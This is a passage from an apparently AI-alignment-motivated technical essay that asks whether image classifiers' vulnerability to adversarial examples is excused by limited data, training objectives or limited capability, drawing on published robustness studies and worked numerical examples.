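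Real images have many more such directions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that when natural data fill only a few of the available dimensions, a classifier can be right on the data but wrong on nearby points in many directions. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes the same point about optimal classifiers. A classifier that is right on all the data can still have adversarial examples if the data leave part of the input space empty, but it has none if the data fill the space and every possible input has a fixed true label.

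The shortage of data reasonably excuses arbitrary answers in directions in which natural data do not vary. It explains less convincingly why people and networks differ, because people have not seen labelled adversarial examples either, yet they usually keep their answers. Something else about human learning or eyesight must settle those cases. The relabelling experiment also showed that some perturbations contain patterns that help classify unaltered photographs. Those patterns vary in natural data, so the data do determine how the network uses them.

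### Stills instead of experience

McDougall attributes image networks' tendency to rely on texture more than shape to the kind of data they get. People see a moving world and build a three-dimensional picture of it, while a classifier gets isolated snapshots. McDougall expects networks trained on video to show this tendency less.

Richer data could plausibly reduce the reliance. Someone who walks around a dog gets hundreds of views in which the animal's shape stays recognizable while the exact pixel values change. Handling a toy dog and a real one also teaches them which differences matter. But motion only weakens patterns that come and go between views, and the texture of the dog's fur and the camera's trace persist throughout a video. McDougall also doesn't report a test of the prediction about video, and a network that relied more on shape could still detect it in a way that small perturbations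 disrupt.

### When more data increases the reliance

To see what unlimited data would do, add back to the ten thousand weak features the strong feature s, which equals the label y 95% of the time. A learner that knows this distribution exactly can calculate the log-odds, the natural logarithm of how many times more probable y = +1 is than y = −1. A weak feature with value x contributes

[(x + 0.1)² − (x − 0.1)²] / 2 = 0.2x,

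and the strong feature contributes ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, times s. The best possible rule therefore takes the sign of

0.2 × (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀,₀₀₀) + 2.9s.

When y is +1, the weak features typically add up to about 1,000, so they contribute about 200 to the log-odds, while the strong feature contributes only 2.9. The strong feature could decide the answer only if the sum of the weak ones came within 15 of zero, which is almost ten standard deviations from its usual value. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.2 turns the 200 into −200, and the strong feature is too small to offset that.

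A learner with little data has reason to rely less on the weak features. If it estimates their weights from two examples, pooling them gives the right answer about 92% of the time, less often than the strong feature alone. Accuracy rises to about 96% with three examples and 99.9% with ten. So the more data a good learner has, the more it should rely on the weak features, which an attacker can reverse. *Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (2022) proves that the weak features also outweigh the strong one in the optimal classifier of a standard linear method.

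Tsipras and colleagues found a hint of this growing reliance in real images. When they trained on small subsets of the data, adversarial training tended to improve accuracy on unaltered images, especially for handwritten digits. As the training sets grew, the improvement shrank, and eventually adversarial training reduced accuracy. We would expect this if ordinary networks need a lot of data to learn fragile patterns well enough to benefit from them, though other explanations are possible.

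In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) object that real images are not like the example. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels differ by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, about seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031. They prove that if classes are at least twice the attack limit apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. They blame the shortfall on training methods, which either let the output change too sharply near the data or generalise poorly.

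The theorem is correct, but the measurement is weaker evidence than it looks. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from the example of ten thousand weak features, the closest two with opposite labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, over 20 times the attacker's limit of 0.2. Random noise alone keeps sampled points far apart in so many dimensions, yet no classifier can be both accurate and robust on that distribution. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements of the images at hand do not guarantee the same separation across the whole distribution. Even when the classes are separate, a robust boundary can take more data to learn. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) gives a case in which many lines classify everything correctly but only one is fully robust, and the learner can find that line only from examples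 near the edges of the classes.

People may be better evidence that accuracy and robustness are compatible. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) starts from this idea and counts a perturbation as adversarial only if a reference observer, such as a person, keeps the same answer. It proves that if this observer's answers are the best possible and only one rule is optimal, ordinary training on enough data also gives robustness. Accuracy and robustness conflict again if the observer is not optimal, like someone in the example who uses only the strong feature. With more data, a network moves closer to the optimal rule and further from this observer. If people likewise ignore patterns that would improve their guesses, collecting more photographs could make networks less like them.

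Different data could change the weights in two ways. It could supply more evidence that survives the attack, but a learner would need about 76 independent features as good as the strong one just to offset weak features that contribute −200. It could also include settings in which the weak features point to the wrong label. If they did so half the time and the learner could not tell when, they would carry no information about the label. The best rule would then use only the strong feature, so the attack would fail.

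That second remedy supports McDougall's excuse better. Pictures from many cameras and hospitals could remove the correlation between a processing trace and a label, but they would not remove the correlation between dogs and the texture of dog fur, which exists whichever camera is used.

### Errors of a network and regularities in the data

Limited data therefore excuses fragility to the extent that attacks exploit a network's errors rather than a real regularity. In the example, perturbations limited to 0.05 and designed against a classifier trained on ten examples reduce its accuracy to 16%. A second classifier, trained on ten other examples, still gets about 99.6% right under the same perturbations because its weights have different errors. If both had learned from the same ten examples, both would fail. Schmidt and colleagues show that a single perturbation, calculated from the training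 examples, can work against every method that learned from them. The transfer of adversarial examples between networks is therefore good evidence of a real regularity only if the networks were trained on separate data.

Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations exploit errors of this kind in image networks. The usual attack changes a picture step by step to make the target network more confident in a chosen wrong label. Nakkiran added the requirement that ten other networks trained on the same task keep giving the correct label. With changes of up to 8/255, the modified attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time, almost as often as the usual attack. But its pictures made a newly trained network give the chosen label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the usual attack.

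When Nakkiran repeated the next-class relabelling experiment with the usual attack, the new network scored 23.7% on the true labels. With the modified attack, it scored 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted labels, so it had learned to match the visible features to the wrong labels.

Nakkiran also built a dataset in which every adversarial example must be an error. The images are all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of them have the wrong label. With black as −1 and white as +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. When a network was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted even the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel were enough to alter its output on almost every test image. After a single pass through the data, the same kind of network was robust. The fragility came from memorising mistakes in a finite sample,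 and a learner trained on each image only once could not have memorised them.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that if such errors explained all adversarial attacks, robustness might just be a matter of reducing overfitting. But the relabelling experiment would then have failed, because a network trained on one classifier's errors would have learned nothing that helps with ordinary photographs. Fixing the errors would still leave the attacks that work by reversing useful features.

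Crawford and colleagues have since measured how often a standard attack does each. They trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting points, and measured how much the perturbation changed the four networks' average output. They scaled the change so that 1 is the typical difference between unaltered pictures of the two classes involved. A score near 0 means the perturbation exploits something peculiar to the attacked network, which they call an adversarial bug. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. The last column is for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimization, which avoids solutions where small changes to the weights would sharply increase the error.

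| Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy under attack, ordinary training | Share scoring below 0.10, ordinary training | Share scoring below 0.10, sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Bugs make up most of the successful attacks when the attacker can change very little, and almost none at the common limit of 8/255. The shares depend on the cut-off, because there is no sharp line between the two kinds. Changing the cut-off to 0.01 lowers the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 23.1%. A separate test by Crawford and colleagues supports the distinction. They made perturbations by Nakkiran's method and then randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the pictures. The attacked network returned to the correct label about 86% of the time. With ordinary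 attacks, it kept the wrong label about 95% of the time.

These shares cover only what a standard attack finds. At the same limit of 8/255, Nakkiran's attack found a bug for nearly every picture. The standard attack rarely finds one, probably because the shared features have more influence on the direction in which it changes the picture. Removing only the shared fragile features, or only the bugs, would therefore not make such a network robust.

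The shares also do not measure the effect of limited data directly. All five networks learned from the same CIFAR-10 photographs, so an accident of that collection could affect all of them and count as a shared feature. The figures may therefore understate what more data could fix. But sharpness-aware training more than halved the share of bugs at 1/255 without any new photographs, so a shortage of data is not their only cause. The average perturbation needed to move the shared features had an L2 length of 0.38, which sharpness-aware training left unchanged and adversarial training raised to 1.61.

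A defender of the hypothesis can therefore blame a shortage of photographs for errors that would shrink as the collection grew, and a lack of perturbed examples for arbitrary answers when images change in ways that natural images don't. Neither explains why a network relies on fragile patterns that help it classify new photographs. The next-class experiment isolates this reliance, and independently trained networks share it. To excuse it, the defender has to claim that a wider range of experience would make the patterns less predictive or supply enough sturdier evidence to outweigh them. That could be true of a trace left by a scanner, but it is much less likely for a texture that identifies an animal in every setting.

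## Does the choice of training objective excuse the reliance?

Ordinary training rewards an image classifier only for naming the right class, so if a faint texture is enough to recognise a dog, training doesn't push the network to learn what a dog is. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis can therefore attribute the reliance on such textures to the objective, the quantity that training minimises or maximises, and expect a learner that has to model the whole picture to rely on them less.

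The theory gives this excuse some support, because the natural latent theorems assume learners that model the observations, and a classifier that only labels images need not model them.

But blaming the training objective narrows the hypothesis, which is meant to cover a wide variety of learning systems and should not need one particular objective. Soon after Wentworth published the 2021 testing plan, a reader suggested that a convergence theorem might need preconditions on the loss function or on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. The narrower those preconditions are, the fewer learning systems the hypothesis would cover. The excuse is also weak unless other objectives produce networks that are harder to fool.

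### The same features under four objectives

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* compares four training objectives on CIFAR-10. Supervised learning, the only one that needs labels, trains the network to predict them. Contrastive learning trains it to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same picture and dissimilar ones to different pictures. Masked image modelling hides patches of a picture and trains the network to fill them in. Diffusion training adds noise to a picture and trains the network to remove it.

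The researchers made two altered versions of the training set. The robust version contains, as nearly as possible, only the features an adversarially trained classifier uses. In the non-robust version, a perturbation of L2 length 0.5 or less carries the features an ordinary classifier uses, while the visible content comes from an unrelated image. They trained a network on each version with each objective and fitted a linear classifier to the network's output. The table gives the linear classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images as a fraction of the accuracy the same objective reaches with the original training images. The last column is for networks trained on the original images and attacked with changes of up to 4/255.

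| Objective | Robust features only | Non-robust features only | Original pictures, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.0% |
| Contrastive | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.2% |
| Masked image modelling | 0.90 | 0.31 | 2.3% |
| Diffusion | 0.83 | 0.51 | 3.4% |

Non-robust features work nearly as well as the original pictures for supervised learning, but much worse for the other objectives. The paper concludes that they are shortcuts specific to one objective, and compares them to a meaningless mark that someone plants in training pictures so that a network will associate it with a label.

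That goes too far, because nobody planted these patterns and the relabelling experiment showed that they carry information about the classes. The other objectives reward a network little for learning that information. If a network trained to reconstruct pictures ignores a perturbation of length 0.5, its squared error rises by only 0.5², or 0.25. Ignoring the visible content of a CIFAR-10 picture would add about 3,072 × 0.25², or 192, because the picture has 3,072 pixel values, which typically vary by about 0.25 around their average.

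The same study's results on transfer help the hypothesis more. Attacks computed on a supervised network worked well against supervised networks of other architectures, but poorly against networks trained with other objectives, even when a contrastive network had the same architecture as the supervised one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* reports in its appendix that fragile features built by attacking networks trained with the other three objectives did not carry over well either. Ilyas and colleagues found agreement among supervised networks, so much of it may come from their shared objective. Robust features carried over to all four objectives, which is roughly what a defender of the hypothesis would predict.

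However, none of the four objectives made a network robust. Accuracy under attack was at most 3.4%, even though perturbations were limited to 4/255, half the usual limit. Changing the objective seems to replace one set of fragile patterns with another.

### Classifiers that model the picture

A generative classifier makes fuller use of a model of the pictures. It learns p(x | y), the probability of picture x given label y, and uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable label. A diffusion model can serve as a generative classifier by trying each label and choosing the one with which it removes added noise most accurately.

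With enough data, a generative classifier gives the same answers as an ordinary one, even though it seems to be exactly what the excuse calls for. In the example of ten thousand weak features and one strong feature, a learner that knows p(x | y) exactly gets the same log-odds from Bayes' rule as before, and the same attack reverses them. Its model of the inputs can't reliably detect the attack either, because the strong feature also disagrees with the weak ones in 5% of ordinary inputs. A generative objective can therefore help only when learning is imperfect or when inputs differ from the training data.

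Changing the training objective can help a great deal when the training data contain misleading cues. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained generative and ordinary classifiers from scratch on five datasets with such cues. In one dataset, the training images are tissue slides from three hospitals and the test images are slides from another. The ordinary classifier scored 78.3% on the new hospital's slides, and the generative classifier scored 90.8%. In another dataset, where the background usually indicates the type of bird, accuracy on the hardest group of pictures was 32.2% for the ordinary classifier and 79.4% for the generative one. The generative classifier did better on the shifted or hardest test cases in all five datasets, though on a set of online comments its accuracy on ordinary test data was about 11 points lower.

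Li and colleagues' explanation is that once a cue such as the background gives the right answer on most training examples, an ordinary classifier's loss on those examples is close to zero, so it has little left to learn from them. A generative classifier still has to account for the bird. But the advantage depends on the data. In a simplified test with one reliable feature, one misleading feature and many noisy ones, a generative method needed only 16 examples to learn to ignore the misleading feature, while an ordinary method needed thousands. When the researchers made the reliable feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse than the ordinary one on both unshifted and shifted data.

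Like more varied data, then, a generative objective helps more with a scanner's trace than with a texture that identifies an animal everywhere.

Generative classifiers also seemed to rely on shape about as much as people do. Researchers test this with pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with a clock's texture. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. People average 96%. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti, all text-to-image models, whereas most ordinary classifiers favour texture.

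The training objective may have had little to do with Imagen's score. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, point out that Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes fine detail. When they did the same to the inputs of a non-generative CLIP model, its shape bias rose from 60% to 91%. Blurring the pictures raised it to 96%, without retraining. The blur also lowered accuracy on distorted pictures from 78% to 72%, the human average.

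The best blur removes roughly the same detail that human vision loses when a picture appears for 200 milliseconds, as it did for the people in these tests. Some of the difference between people and networks may therefore come from their different inputs rather than from what they learned. An attacker who knows about the blur can still look for coarser patterns that survive it, so blurring isn't a defence.

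Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, isolated the objective by changing nothing else. They used networks that can both classify a picture and estimate how probable it is. The objective for such a network splits into two parts,

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x),

where the first term rewards correct labels and the second rewards a good model of the pictures. They trained 11 versions of the same architecture, moving the weight on the second term from 0 to 1. As it increased, so did shape bias, up to nearly 70%. A filter on the input can't explain this trend, because every version received the same kind of input.

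In six comparisons with people, including judgements of glossiness and the parts of a picture that people find informative, the most human-like network was always trained on a mixture of objectives. The best weight on the generative term varied between comparisons, from about 0.3 to 0.8. The choice of objective therefore affects how human-like a network is, but none of the six comparisons involves adversarial perturbations.

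The benefits also differ between kinds of generative model. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) tests a model that builds an image in stages, from coarse to fine. On most shifted datasets it had no noticeable advantage over ordinary classifiers, whereas a diffusion classifier did very well on sketches. The paper attributes the difference to training on noisy images rather than to the generative objective. This is plausible because a network trained to remove noise has to handle altered pixels.

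Noise training seems to give only limited protection against an attacker. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports that simple classifiers built on a diffusion model's internal features gain some adversarial robustness, but less than from adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that this robustness drops substantially when the attack averages over the model's random noise. The same paper notes that the leading models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, still depend on adversarial training.

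### Putting the attacker into the objective

Adversarial training changes the objective directly. In the form introduced by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, which *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes, it minimises the worst-case loss

E[max over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y)],

which is the average penalty after the most damaging allowed change to each picture. In practice, the training program takes a small step that increases the penalty, brings the perturbation back within the bound if it has gone too far, and repeats this several times. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty on the altered picture, and moves on to the next ones.

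Cleaning the training data is not enough to make a network robust, because the network can apparently still learn fragile detectors from data chosen for their robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on images rewritten to contain only robust features, and it resisted small perturbations fairly well. But when *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* repeated the experiment with an L2 limit of 0.5 on the perturbations, accuracy was 15.7% under the kind of attack used in the original work and 3.7% under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks.

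People make two decisions when they set the objective. They choose which perturbations to allow, and they keep the label y for every picture within the bound because they judge that people would still give the same answer.

In the example of weak and strong features, the first decision determines what the network learns. If the attacker may shift each feature by 0.05, the average of the weak features still has a mean of 0.05y under attack, five standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so adversarial training keeps them. If the attacker may shift each feature by 0.2, the weak features point to the wrong label, and the best response is to drop them and rely on the strong feature. The best response changes at a limit of about 0.1. The data don't determine what the limit should be, so someone has to choose it.

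But the data must already contain the strong feature. Without it, a network trained against shifts of 0.2 could do no better than guess. Adversarial training therefore selects among patterns in the data, and the difficult question is whether the patterns it selects are special for any reason other than the bound.

### Attacks on robust networks also change what people see

The best evidence that they are special comes from an experiment on people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) computed perturbations against an ordinary ResNet-50 and against versions trained to resist L2 perturbations of length 1, 3 or 10. They showed the altered pictures to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal.

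Perturbations made with the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers, even at a length of 30. At the same length, perturbations made with the network trained at 3 changed about 90% of answers. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. As a control, the researchers moved pictures the same distance towards randomly chosen pictures of the target animal, which had no such effect. Showing the pictures for between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

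People changed their answers, so these perturbations are not imperceptible as defined here. A perturbation of length 30, spread evenly, changes each pixel value by about 20 steps out of 255. That length is still small compared with the typical distance of 130 between two photographs in the collection. Perturbations had to be about twice as strong to disrupt people as much as they disrupted the robust network.

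The training objective required stability only for changes up to a length of 3, and it contained no information about which larger changes would make a person see a bird instead of a dog. The researchers therefore had not built in the network's agreement with people at a length of 30. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a similar effect in handwritten digits, where an attack on a robust classifier deletes part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4. It suggests that people use at least some of the features that survive adversarial training.

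The choice of bound still mattered. Networks trained with a bound of 1 were less like people, and perturbations made with networks trained at 10 disrupted people's answers less for a given perturbation length. Gaziv and colleagues also found that perturbations from networks trained with an L-infinity bound were significantly worse than those from networks trained with an L2 bound at steering people towards a chosen animal. This sensitivity to the bound fits the complaint of a commenter on the post about squiggles, who argued that adversarial training patches symptoms by making a network rely less on certain features, and that it needs a model of what the attacker may do.

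### Do robust networks resemble one another?

If adversarial training uncovers concepts that the data favour, robust networks of different designs should also become more alike. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) measures whether image changes that leave one network's representation unchanged do the same for another's. Adversarial training raised this overlap to a high level for CIFAR-10 networks of different architectures. The same year, Haydn Jones and colleagues made the bolder proposal that robust networks learn similar representations almost regardless of how they are built and trained.

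*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) retested the proposal with four similarity measures and three datasets. On ImageNet, representations became more similar by all four measures as robustness increased. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, similarity increased significantly by only one measure, which compares each picture's nearest neighbours. The trend was more consistent on images altered to contain only the features that one of the networks uses, which suggests that robust networks rely on more of the same features.

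On ordinary pictures, however, robust networks' answers matched one another less often than ordinary networks' answers did. Lower accuracy probably explains some of this, since networks can make different mistakes. But when Klabunde and colleagues replaced the final layer of each robust ImageNet network with a newly trained one, agreement rose above that of ordinary networks, even though accuracy fell. Much of the disagreement therefore came from how the final layer turned similar representations into labels. In this report's terms, robust networks may share more of their concepts but still use them differently to choose an answer.

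Greater similarity between adversarially trained networks is weaker support for the hypothesis than it looks. Adversarial training rules out many features, so the networks will overlap more whether or not the remaining features are natural. Training networks only on tiny thumbnails would probably also make them more alike, but that wouldn't show that thumbnails reveal the natural concepts.

### A classifier modelled on the eye

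One can try to copy conditions of human vision instead of specifying an attacker. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, reasoned that people see an object at many resolutions and through constant small eye movements. Their classifier receives four copies of a picture at once, at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, with random noise, shifts and changes of contrast and colour. It also combines predictions from several of its layers, because they found that when an attack fools the final layer, earlier layers often still detect the original object. The rule for combining them, called CrossMax, keeps a single overconfident layer from deciding the answer.

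Without adversarial training, the classifier reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under a standard attack of size 8/255. The attacks that still succeeded often made changes that people could interpret as parts of the target class. The result seemed to show that a network could become robust, and use roughly the features people use, without attacks in its training objective.

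A later evaluation lowered the figures considerably. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the classifier with the published code and found that its random noise and CrossMax hid the directions in which an attacker should change the picture. They therefore computed perturbations on a copy that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, averaging over many draws of the noise, and applied them to the real classifier.

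| Accuracy at a limit of 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| Standard attack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Best of the adapted attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Fort discovered a bug in the first version of their evaluation that allowed perturbations ten times too large. The table gives the corrected results, from 100 test images per dataset. Some successful perturbations still look meaningful, such as one that turns a cat into a dog, but others do not.

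Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose attacks typically look meaningful to people will also be robust. The corrected results are evidence against that as a general rule, although Zhang and colleagues still consider using several resolutions valuable for interpreting networks and generating images. The corrected results also provide much weaker support for convergent abstraction than the original figures appeared to. The design was not a neutral objective either, since its authors chose the resolutions and the noise based on human vision.

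### Finding a concept or imposing a preference

Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the notion of robustness comes from people rather than from the data. If so, adversarial training makes a network more human-like by adding a human preference about which pictures count as close. A defender of the hypothesis would answer that this preference only removes distractions, and that the network then finds a concept the data already favoured.

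Both accounts predict that adversarial training will help, so its success doesn't help us choose between them. The results of Gaziv and colleagues favour the defender, because the agreement with people extended far beyond the training bound. The finding that robust features carried over to all four objectives also favours the defender. But the researchers picked out those features with an adversarially trained network, so the human choice of bound had already shaped the set they tested.

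A better test would impose a preference that people do not have. Researchers could let an attacker make large changes to coarse shapes but only tiny changes to fine texture, keep the labels fixed, and train networks of several architectures against that attacker. These networks would have to rely on texture. If they matched networks trained with the usual bounds in accuracy, in similarity to one another, and in how much their features helped contrastive and generative learners, then the bound would mostly determine which features networks learn, and the data would favour human concepts no more than alien ones. A defender of the hypothesis should expect the texture networks to do worse on all three measures.

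A defender of the hypothesis would have an even stronger case if a network trained on an objective that didn't refer to perturbations were about as hard to fool as an adversarially trained one. If several unrelated objectives of this kind gave the same result, it would be hard to explain the robustness as a preference that someone had put in by hand.

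## Does limited capability excuse the reliance?

A defender of the hypothesis can also argue that image networks rely on fragile patterns because they are not yet very good, and that better ones will stop doing so without any training against attacks. We can test this because networks have improved a great deal since researchers first found adversarial examples. Fooling more accurate classifiers does take larger perturbations, but those perturbations have moved away from the parts of a picture that people use, and small changes still mislead the general-purpose models of 2026.

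### The valley of confused abstractions

The argument starts from a curve by Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. The curve shows how easily people can understand models as they get stronger. Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) and warned that the post was only an interpretation of Olah's views.

Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to express the concepts their task requires, so they use confused approximations. With more capacity, the concepts become crisper. Olah had found, for example, that the image classifier InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. Beyond roughly human level, Olah expected concepts to stay crisp but become alien to people.

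McDougall calls the dip in this curve the "valley of confused abstractions" and places adversarial examples in it. But McDougall attributes them to the input data, and a stronger classifier would not change the data. The curve also plots how well people can understand a network, not how easily an attacker can fool it. It supports a prediction about attacks only if we assume that detectors improve along with concepts.

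On that assumption, the smallest successful perturbation should grow as models get better at ordinary tasks, at least up to human level, because an attacker would have to overcome the same robust evidence that people rely on. Successful perturbations should also look more meaningful to people. An attack on a picture of a dog would have to change the muzzle or the ears, because faint speckle in the background would no longer fool the model.

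The example of ten thousand weak features and one strong one shows how this could fail. Suppose a limited learner can combine only 100 of the weak features with the strong one. Those weak features typically contribute about 2 to the log-odds, less than the strong feature's 2.9. The learner's best rule is about 96% accurate on ordinary inputs and about 65% accurate when an attacker shifts each weak feature by 0.2. A learner that can combine all ten thousand is more accurate on ordinary inputs, but the same attack makes it wrong almost every time. The extra capability makes it more fragile because the weak features are real evidence. In the example of the two concentric spheres, the fragility came from errors, so a better learner would be more robust.

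### What Yudkowsky and Christiano expected

Alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about this in a 2018 exchange that *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, to leave "weird squiggles" in what a network learns. These are special inputs that look typical but get the wrong answer. He did not think that any amount of computing power available in the universe would be enough on its own to remove them.

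Christiano's best guess was that a network needs more capacity, and hence more data, to correctly classify every perturbation of natural images than to classify most of them. Christiano thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

Neither of them predicted that ordinary training would produce robust networks once the networks were capable enough. Christiano's more optimistic view still relies on someone including an attacker in the training objective. Excusing the reliance as a result of limited capability therefore requires a stronger claim than either of them made.

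### Larger perturbations in the wrong places

Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, tested both parts of the prediction on 283 networks. For each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they searched for the smallest L2 perturbation that changed each network's answer. They then compared the perturbations with maps from human participants showing which parts of each picture matter for recognising the object. For animals, these maps tend to highlight the face.

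The first part of the prediction held. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet took larger perturbations to fool, with a rank correlation of 0.70. The most accurate network was about as hard to fool as adversarially trained ResNet-50s, although it was about 22 points more accurate.

Some of this trend could come from the method. The attack took only three steps, so it may have missed shorter perturbations, especially on newer designs. However, a very small test with a slower and stronger attack gave a similar pattern. Some networks also take larger images, and the same change per pixel has a greater L2 length when there are more pixels. Image size can't explain the whole trend, because the correlation was 0.72 with the L-infinity bound, which does not add up changes across pixels.

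The second part failed. The perturbations matched the human maps less well as accuracy rose (correlation −0.53). The average correlation between perturbation and map was 0.38 for one network with 79% accuracy. It was −0.15 for the most accurate network, at almost 90%, so that network's perturbations slightly tended to avoid the parts that people use.

The maps measure meaning imperfectly because they record only where people find useful evidence. A network that relied on meaningless speckle on a monkey's face would still match them well. Even so, the trend is the opposite of what was predicted. A defender could reply that the best networks have already passed human level on this task and reached the alien part of Olah's curve. But then the networks would be using unfamiliar evidence because they are so capable, and limited capability could not excuse it.

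Linsley and colleagues improved both measures at once by penalizing networks during training for relying on different parts of a picture than people do. A ResNet-50 trained this way needed perturbations with an average length of 14.69, compared with 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, and was 14% more accurate. The method is useful for building robust networks, but the agreement with people came from training on maps of what people rely on, so the result does not show that capability leads to such agreement.

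Other kinds of robustness have improved with scale. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* cited a 22-billion-parameter vision transformer with a shape bias of 87%, not far below the human average. Another commenter asked whether the model's size had caused this or its designers had been aiming for it, and we can't tell from the figure alone.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on pictures with mostly visible alterations, such as coloured masks, blur and changes of artistic style. They measured how often an alteration made a model misclassify a picture it had classified correctly before. This rate fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size and about 3 for each tenfold increase in training data. By their formula for data, going from 1.2 million training images to 22 billion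 lowers the rate from about 36% to 23%, but some of that drop is due to size, because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. These results fit Wentworth's expectation that good abstractions keep working when the data change a little, but they don't measure the effect of the worst imperceptible change.

### What more computing power buys

Christiano's claim about adversarial training has had a more direct test. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. They fitted curves that predict performance under attack from network size and the number and quality of the images. They then used these curves to build a network that scored 74% under attack at the usual limit of 8/255, three percentage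 points above the previous record.

Training that network took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The curves predict that accuracy under attack will rise slowly and level off near 90%, and that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times as many. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

In a small study, people also scored around 90% on these attacks, because about a tenth of the altered pictures no longer looked like their original label. People can see the change that matters in those pictures, so they are not adversarial examples as defined here, but the standard benchmark still counts the network's answer as a mistake.

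Taken literally, the curves favour Christiano, because a network trained with a finite number of operations, 10³⁰, would do as well as people. But they extrapolate across about nine powers of ten from one dataset of tiny pictures and one kind of attack. Yudkowsky worried about any errors that a powerful intelligence could find, including those outside 8/255 of a photograph. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* tentatively sided with Christiano in 2024, mainly because of the experiments in which attacks on robust networks also changed what people saw.

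### Everything a network would call a cat

Robust networks still differ greatly from people on inputs that are not photographs. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the network's confidence until it passed 90%, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1.

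They then estimated how many dimensions the samples fill. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of the samples along their principal directions, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the samples vary along them. The main measure is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

This measure equals k if the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others. For comparison, the team also applied it to natural images of each class.

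| Network | Possible dimensions | Natural images of a class | Inputs the network assigns to a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| CLIP, small pictures | 3,072 | about 10 | about 2,650 |
| Ordinary ImageNet classifier | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP, full-size pictures | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |

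For CLIP, the team replaced the confidence threshold with a threshold on how well a picture matches a text. The dimension was about the same for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

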